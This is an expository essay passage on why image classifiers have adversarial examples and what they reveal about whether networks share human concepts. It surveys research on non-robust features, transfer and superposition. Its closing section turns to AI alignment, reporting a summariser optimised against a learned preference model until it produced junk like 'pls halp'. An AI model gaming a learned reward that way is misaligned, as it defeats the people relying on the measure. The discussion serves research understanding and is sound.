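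Some of what a network accepts as a member of a class is peculiar to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes metamers made to match the late layers of several networks at once. With a suitable search method, these can look natural and recognisable, though metamers for a single network's late layers do not. So the images that several networks all treat as equivalent to a photograph may be much closer to the images that people treat as equivalent to it.

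People may also perceive a little of what networks respond to in adversarial images. When Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which labels networks would give these images, the participants did better than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalyzed the data using the full distribution of responses instead of a summary figure, and found much less agreement between people and networks than the original study reported.

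### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Test sets don't contain static, so misclassifying it doesn't lower a network's test accuracy. But some adversarial changes exploit patterns that help the network classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with an experiment on mislabelled pictures.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. A feature is useful if the number is correlated with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives an attack. The paper focuses on features that are useful but not robust. These are correlated with the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse the correlation by changing the image slightly.

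To test whether networks rely on such features, they took each training image, say a cat, and altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as another class, say "dog". They then gave it the label "dog". To people, the resulting training set looks entirely mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
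|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last row, the visible content is misleading because every cat has the same wrong label. A network that learned only from what people see would classify ordinary cats as dogs. The network that reached 43.7% must therefore have learned from the small adversarial changes, and what it learned must also be present in ordinary photographs.

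Goh (2019) pointed out a possible alternative explanation for the result with random labels in *Robust Feature Leakage*. An attack towards "dog" may add a faint trace of features that are robust and perhaps visible. A simple classifier that could use only robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on the randomly labelled set, but only 6.8% after training on the set with fixed wrong labels. The second figure is below chance, so this kind of leakage does not explain the 43.7%.

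Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the experiment is a special case of learning from another network's errors. He trained a network on images that were all mislabelled but otherwise unaltered, and it too worked on the original test set. In reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, described a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on that label can learn the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs. They think the same process occurs in their own experiment. But people can see a green background, so success in learning from another network's mistakes doesn't by itself show that the useful patterns are invisible to us.

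Later papers disagree about how meaningful the patterns are to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are entangled with robust features and may be easier to interpret than adversarial changes suggest. The paper distinguishes these features from dataset artefacts unrelated to robust features. A network that recognises a bird partly by the fine texture of its feathers has a concept much closer to ours than one that relies on compression artefacts in the image files.

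Ilyas and colleagues showed that some adversarial examples come from useful features, but *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that others do not. Nakkiran's attack alters an image to push one network towards a wrong label while ten similar networks still classify it correctly. The table compares this attack with a standard one, both limited to perturbations of at most 8/255.

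| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Same wrong label from a newly trained network | Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the altered ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran's changes fool the original network almost every time, but a new network trained on the changed images learns only the wrong names for the visible objects. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates adversarial examples that a new network can learn something useful from and those that it can't. It calls the second kind "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights.

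Both kinds of example can lie within the same distance of the same photograph, so we can't tell which kind an error is just because it is nearby. Engstrom and colleagues accept that bugs exist and that concentration of measure could cause them, but they argue that an account based only on bugs predicts the wrong result for the mislabelled pictures. If adversarial changes merely pushed images into nearby error regions, a network trained on those images would learn nothing about ordinary photographs.

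### Why attacks transfer

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different design and different training images. In Nakkiran's test, the standard attack led a new network to the same wrong label 52.1% of the time. The concentration theorems don't predict this, because two networks could have their nearby errors in different places. The theorem by Fawzi and his co-authors about shared changes doesn't explain it either, because it applies equally to networks and people, and these attacks usually don't change the labels people give.

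Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared features. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to find the same non-robust patterns, so a change that exploits those patterns affects both. To test this, they trained networks of five designs on the mislabelled pictures made with a sixth network. The sixth network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures. Nakkiran's attack also fits this explanation, since his changes don't transfer to other networks and networks learn nothing from them.

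Transfer is therefore evidence that a pattern comes from the data rather than from an accident of one network's training. Separately trained networks may have concepts that differ from people's in the same way, because they all use regularities in photographs that people ignore.

### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. To represent more features, it has to use directions that are not all at right angles, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others.

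A small example shows how this can cause an adversarial example. Suppose a network has to report which of five classes has the most evidence, but can store the evidence in only two dimensions. It represents the classes as five arrows spaced 72 degrees apart, in the order cat, dog, frog, ship, truck. The score for a class is its own evidence plus the evidence for every other class multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The cosine is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for classes two places apart. With 0.50 of evidence for a cat and 0.45 for a dog, the scores are 0.64 and 0.60, so the network correctly answers "cat". Adding 0.10 of evidence for a frog lowers the cat score to 0.56 and raises the dog score to 0.64, so the network answers "dog", though the cat still has the most evidence.

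In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on tasks of this form, where they could calculate the correct class after every change to the input. Their attacks closely matched those predicted from the arrangement of directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it stored each class at right angles to the others, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, because any attack that changed the network's answer also changed the correct class.

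The same account can explain transfer. When Stevinson and colleagues let the evidence for different classes vary independently, separately trained networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When they made certain classes tend to occur together, the arrangements were more similar, and 98% of attacks transferred with the strongest such pattern. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared patterns in the images, while in this account the networks share a way of packing features together. In both accounts, the similarity comes from the data.

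In this account, a network could be easy to fool even if it used only evidence that people would consider relevant to each class. It would misclassify some inputs because it has too few dimensions to keep the evidence for different classes separate. How easily it is fooled depends much less on the number of input dimensions than on the ratio of features to the dimensions available for storing them.

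Evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues forced a CIFAR-10 network to store its ten classes in two dimensions, and the overlap between classes then predicted the side effects of attacks well, with a correlation of 0.89. But that network classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. In networks without a forced bottleneck, the effect was stronger when a penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions they used. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that, in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changes robustness, and changing robustness changes superposition. In a real image network, its experiments could test only the second effect, because no method exists for controlling superposition directly. Stevinson and colleagues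 conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable, and that an attack will exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

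## How much adversarial examples still say about concepts

Premise G4 of the geometric reply is sound, but it helps the reply only if a network that shared our concepts would be about as likely to have adversarial examples as one that didn't. Concentration of measure doesn't make adversarial examples that likely for photographs, since an error region can contain 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs and barely grow when nearby images are added. But leftover random weights, badly placed boundaries and crowded internal storage could all produce adversarial examples in a network whose concept is otherwise close to ours.

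### Three cases from even odds

Suppose that, before anyone attacks a network, we think there is a 50% chance that its concept of a bird diverges from ours. Let *a* be the probability of finding adversarial examples if the concepts diverge, and *b* the probability if they don't. Once someone finds adversarial examples, the probability of divergence is *a*/(*a* + *b*), by Bayes' theorem. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate how much that probability can vary.

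| *a* (concepts diverge) | *b* (concept shared) | Probability of divergence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

The first row represents the boldest version of the geometric reply, that every network is certain to have adversarial examples, so finding them doesn't change the probability of divergence. The second row represents the view that a good concept usually protects a network, so finding adversarial examples roughly triples the odds of divergence. In the third row, ordinary training produces them in almost any network, whatever concept it has learned, so finding them barely changes the probability.

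The first row can't be right for photographs, because people label them robustly. Choosing between the other two is harder. Attackers can fool practically every image classifier that has had only ordinary training, which could be because ordinary training makes networks fragile whatever they learn, or because it doesn't teach them our concepts. Toy tasks help because we know the right concept for them. Further training made Gilmer's perfect two-spheres network vulnerable again, and the standard method that Lange and colleagues improved on can be fragile even when it is almost always right. These results are evidence that *b* is high for ordinary training.

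The arithmetic doesn't depend on why *b* is high. A defender of the geometric reply can therefore give up the geometry, attribute the high *b* to ordinary training instead, and keep much of the conclusion. But *b* would then depend on the training method, whereas the geometry of the input space is the same for every network. Adversarial training removes some of the causes of fragility, so an error that survives it is better evidence about a network's concept than an error in an undefended network, provided that people don't make the same error.

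Attacked photographs aren't independent evidence, because one steep direction in a network can put an error near every photograph in the test set. If they were independent, with *a* at 0.95 and *b* at 0.9, a hundred of them would raise the probability of divergence from 0.5 to more than 0.99. Testing more networks also adds less evidence than it would if their errors were independent, because attacks often transfer between them.

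### What their existence supports

"Diverges" could simply mean that the two concepts aren't identical. In that case *b* is zero, because a network that sorted every input as people do couldn't misclassify any of them. A single adversarial example would then prove that the concepts diverge, and no theorem about geometry could weaken that proof. But a single mistake on an ordinary test photograph would prove it too, and even two people seldom have identical concepts.

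The gross version of the argument works only if nearby errors rule out a network whose concept is nearly ours, and they don't. In the earlier example of "light" and "dark" static images, the class depends only on the first value. A classifier could label these images correctly except when the first value falls in one of sixteen narrow stripes, each a millionth of the range wide, centred on 8/255, 24/255, 40/255 and so on up to 248/255. It would get 16 images in a million wrong, yet every image would be within 8/255 of an error that an attacker could reach by changing one value, without changing the correct class.

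Now widen each stripe to 8/255. The classifier gets half of all images wrong, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0%, exactly as before. An attack finds the nearest error and gives no indication of how many others there are. (This example also works in one dimension, so high-dimensional geometry isn't needed to make the point.)

Ordinary testing would immediately distinguish these two classifiers, and it shows that good image classifiers misclassify few natural photographs. Researchers can estimate how common errors are among altered photographs by making random changes. Sutton and colleagues found that random changes several times as large as those in a successful attack seldom fooled their networks, so errors seem to be rare among images close to most photographs.

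Adversarial examples can be rare and still very numerous. The essay *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby* makes this point about high-dimensional spaces in general. If each value of a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to eight whole brightness steps in either direction, which is the usual limit, there are about 10^3,780 possible images. A network that misclassified one in 10^100 of them would make about 10^3,680 errors around a single photograph, but nobody sampling those images at random would ever find one.

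So the same network can seem grossly wrong if we count its errors and nearly right if we measure the share of inputs it gets wrong. Which measure matters depends on which inputs we care about. Freiesleben points out that the data determine the best possible predictor only for inputs that have some chance of occurring. Some attacks produce inputs outside that range, where a network has to extrapolate and may not be competent.

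Freiesleben also describes the philosopher Boge's view that networks learn something between a shared concept and an alien one, which Boge calls a "functional concept proxy". Such a proxy can stand in for a concept in certain contexts, but it doesn't capture the concept's meaning or its relations to other concepts. A proxy for "bird" might well work on nearly all photographs and fail on altered ones.

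The existence of adversarial examples therefore proves the weak conclusion, which was never much in doubt, but adds little evidence for the strong one.

### Explaining a divergence does not remove it

A supporter of the concept-divergence argument could accept every explanation of adversarial examples given so far and reply that none of them matters. If a network's random starting weights have left its scores steep in directions that people ignore, the network still gives different labels to two pictures that people label alike, and explaining the steepness doesn't remove that disagreement.

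If a concept is a way of sorting inputs, this reply is correct and the difference is real. The explanations can still help someone judge how large the difference is and how to reduce it.

A better answer develops the objection, raised by Krueger's reader, that the fault may lie in how the network processes the picture and not in what it counts as a bird. If Freiesleben's child, who has learned addition, reads a smudged 7 as a 1, she gets the sum wrong. But nobody would say that she can't add, because she would get it right if someone read the problem aloud. She adds the way other people do, even though she sorts marks on paper differently. Similarly, a network might look for the same things in a bird as we do, such as a beak and feathers, but wrongly detect a beak because of a faint pattern in the pixels.

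Reading the sum aloud helps locate the child's mistake because it bypasses her reading and leaves her arithmetic alone. We can try the same with a network by repairing its input and changing nothing else. The linear classifier described earlier had 2,500 unused input values that kept their random weights. Resetting those values to mid-grey before classifying a picture removes the weakness and leaves everything the classifier learned from the data in place, so it seems fair to call the weakness an input fault.

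Real networks may have faults of this kind. If a filter replaced each picture with the nearest one that an image generator can produce, the two ordinary networks that Fawzi and his co-authors tested would be at least ten times harder to fool on generated pictures, with no change to their weights. (Building such a filter, and making it fast, is another matter.)

But input faults can't account for everything. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled pictures, a new network learned to recognise ordinary photographs from the adversarial changes alone. Some of those changes must therefore contain patterns that networks use as evidence for "cat", and a filter that removed them would remove some of that evidence. Buckner reports that when Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from a training set, the resulting networks were less vulnerable but also less accurate on natural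 images.

A network also has no clear point where perception ends and classification begins, because training adjusts all the layers together. The distinction is useful only where someone can repair one part and show that the other still works. Such cases are worth looking for, because a fault in perception is probably easier to fix than a concept that groups things wrongly.

Zhou and Firestone suggested another kind of gap. According to Buckner, they think networks judge what a picture looks like much as people do, but can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is. A person can see a dog in a cloud without believing the cloud is a dog. Nobody built that ability into image classifiers or trained them for it, so perhaps we shouldn't expect them to have it. The later reanalysis of Zhou and Firestone's data leaves this appealing idea with little support.

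### Whose concept is correct

Calling a network's label a mistake assumes that people are right. Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* questions that assumption using a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", yet only the first seems reasonable to believe about emeralds in general.

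The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but a definition of "green" could too. Suppose people grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue before the date and green after it. They could define our "green" as "grue before the date and bleen afterwards", and it would seem just as contrived to them. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our habits. W. V. Quine was more optimistic. He argued that evolution shaped which similarities people notice, and that noticing the useful ones helped our ancestors survive.

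If a network and a person agree on every test photograph, the photographs don't favour either one's concept, much as past observations of emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". Buckner argues that Quine gives us a practical reason to trust the similarities we notice, but doesn't show that other similarities would work less well. Non-robust features do predict labels, and if science made better progress by using them, someone who thinks like Quine should be willing to do so.

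However, a pattern can be useful for prediction without being a property of the thing it predicts. Buckner proposes a third category between signal and noise, the artefact, which comes partly from the method of observation. A lens flare in a photograph contains information about where the light was, but its shape and colour depend largely on the lens. When Buckner lived in Germany, light flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a visual migraine, and he had no migraines elsewhere in the country. The jagged shapes he saw during these migraines predicted the forest perfectly, but they were not features of the forest.

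An example from signal processing is closer to neural networks. A sum of smooth waves that approximates a signal with a sudden jump will overshoot at the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot is a good guide to where the jump is, but it is misleading about how high the signal goes.

Buckner doesn't claim that non-robust features are artefacts. Some birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that people can't, and these contrasts affect which mates they choose. So a feature isn't necessarily an artefact just because people can't see it. No definition of "artefact" works for every purpose either, since a film director may deliberately add lens flares that a photographer might want to remove.

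He suggests three ways to make progress. One is to find out which design choices produce which patterns. For example, early image generators covered their pictures with faint checkerboards, which researchers could reduce after tracing them to the step length of one operation. Another is to see whether many different methods find the same feature. The last is to test whether acting on the feature changes anything. For example, a migraine drug would alter the jagged shapes but not the forest.

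Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if the methods are similar. The toy networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied could share an artefact, such as the way they pack features together, because they had the same kind of data and the same shortage of dimensions. The test of acting on a feature is hard to apply to photographs, because editing a picture of a bird doesn't change the bird. The test is better suited to Buckner's main scientific example, AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold. He speculates that it relies on patterns spread across a whole protein that people can't grasp. If those patterns also helped chemists produce a particular fold, they would be hard to dismiss as artefacts.

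On this view, adversarial examples don't by themselves show that the network's concept is wrong. Attackers usually make them artificially, and Buckner thinks there is usually no fact about what such images "really" depict. He compares them to computer-made versions of a famous photograph of a dress that looked blue to some people and gold to others. The real dress had a colour, but there may be no correct answer about the colour of the dress in an artificial picture.

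That is more convincing for patterns generated from static than for altered photographs. A photograph of a panda still shows a panda after a faint pattern is added to the file. If the labels describe the photographed scene, the human answer is correct and the network's answer of "gibbon" is wrong. The case for a correct answer is weaker for the generated patterns, although "none of these" seems safe.

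The concept-divergence argument requires only that the network's concept differ from the human one. Buckner's doubts apply to the further claim that this difference is a defect, so they leave the argument intact. A feature that seems alien today also might not remain so. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, so "smartphone" became a human concept only recently. If biologists learned to see and name the patterns that a network uses, those would become human concepts too. Until then, anyone who wants a network to apply the existing human concept can justifiably treat the difference as a fault, even if the network's concept predicts better.

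### Better evidence than existence

We can compare how much an image must change before a network misclassifies it with how much it must change before people do. Relative to the length of an image, the usual 8/255 change is about 300 times longer than the change that fooled Fawzi's two ordinary networks on a quarter of generated pictures, yet people still recognize most photographs altered this much. The comparison is rough, because the pictures came from different sources and the attack on the photographs wasn't aimed at people. Still, a boundary that was only slightly out of place would be unlikely to produce such a large gap. An input fault could, so the gap is better evidence that networks and people don't share a boundary than that they don't share a concept.

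The appearance of the successful changes is often more informative. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo designed changes to fool adversarially trained networks, and those changes also swayed people. That would be a strange coincidence if the networks' concepts were grossly different from ours. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a match has a 5% chance if the concepts are grossly different and a 50% chance if they are nearly the same. The match then lowers the probability of a gross difference from 50% to about 9%.

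The changes that fool ordinary networks mostly look like noise to us, but this is weaker evidence that their concepts differ from ours. A grossly different concept would produce such changes, but so would an input fault or a blind spot in one set of weights. Adversarially trained networks' answers on the difficult pictures by Reznik and colleagues showed that these networks don't fully share our concepts either.

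Behaviour far from the data gives the most direct support for the gross version. When a network confidently labels static "cat", people see no cat, and there is no nearby photograph whose label the network might have carried over. One could probably fix this error by adding static to the training set with the label "none of these". That might improve the concept or correct only this error, and finding out would require testing the network on kinds of input it had never seen. Adversarial training passes such a test, because it uses only images close to photographs but also improves what a network accepts far from them.

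Ordinary photographs can sometimes reveal that a network has learned the wrong concept. Freiesleben mentions a network that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A picture of a wolf on a lawn would expose this mistake without an adversarial attack, and would show exactly what the mistake is. Freiesleben adds that better data can often prevent such mistakes. But he also counts transfer learning, in which a network trained for one task helps with another, as evidence that networks do learn some human concepts.

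### Searching for errors and optimising for the best instance

If the milder diagnosis is right, a network's concept is nearly the same as ours, and its errors are so rare that nobody encounters one by chance. Whether the concept is safe to rely on then depends on how people use it.

An attacker searches for inputs on which the network's output differs from human judgment. An optimiser searches for whatever scores highest under the network's concept, such as the most cat-like picture or the best plan by some learned standard of a good outcome. This difference suggests that perhaps only a deliberate search for errors finds the dramatic ones, a hopeful conjecture that writers on AI alignment have discussed. If so, the picture that the network scores as most cat-like would look like a cat to us, and by analogy, a future that an AI system optimised by its learned standard would be fairly good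 by ours.

One can test the conjecture on images by searching for the one that a classifier scores highest. For ordinary networks, the result is usually noise and fine repeated patterns, and CLIP also gives high scores to some images of static. The conjecture therefore fails, at least for these networks.

Mind (2017), in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, sees no real difference between the two kinds of search. Goodhart's curse is the tendency of hard optimisation to pick out the errors in an imperfect measure of value. Suppose a neural network estimates the high-level features of the world that determine what we value. A system that can change the world can then push those estimates up, much as an attacker pushes up a score by changing pixels. Mind calls this the standard problem of adversarial examples.

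An adversarial attack and an optimiser search in the same way, but an attack on a photograph normally has to stay within a small distance of it. An optimiser has no such limit, so it can move into regions that the training data never covered, where the network's concept is least likely to match ours. In this respect, optimisation is more dangerous than an attack, even though nobody involved wants to cause an error.

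A network's rare errors matter more when it is used to search through many options. Suppose a network judges plans correctly except for one in a trillion, and rates those bad plans above every good one. If it chooses the best of a thousand ordinary plans, the chance that it picks a bad one is about one in a billion. But if a system uses it to search through ten trillion plans, it will almost certainly pick a bad one. A search that follows the network's gradients, as attacks on images do, doesn't have to try the plans one by one.

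Something similar has happened with text. OpenAI researchers trained a network to predict which summaries people prefer, then optimised a summariser against its scores. When they optimised too far, the summaries filled with tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp", which the scoring network evidently rated highly. The scoring network was small by today's standards, and a larger one might have withstood more optimisation.

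Image generators draw convincing faces and seldom leave out the nostrils, but they normally produce typical samples from what they have learned, and errors are rarest among those. Their success therefore doesn't show that the learned concept of a face would hold up under optimisation. Testing that would mean searching for the picture that the model scores as most face-like.

The contrast suggests optimising less as a precaution. A system could choose at random from the best-scoring 1% of ordinary plans instead of searching for the single best plan. Alignment researchers call such a system a quantiliser. With the same network and the same one-in-a-trillion error rate, it would pick a bad plan at most once in ten billion choices. But it can only choose from ordinary plans, so it would be of little use for finding plans that people would never have thought of.
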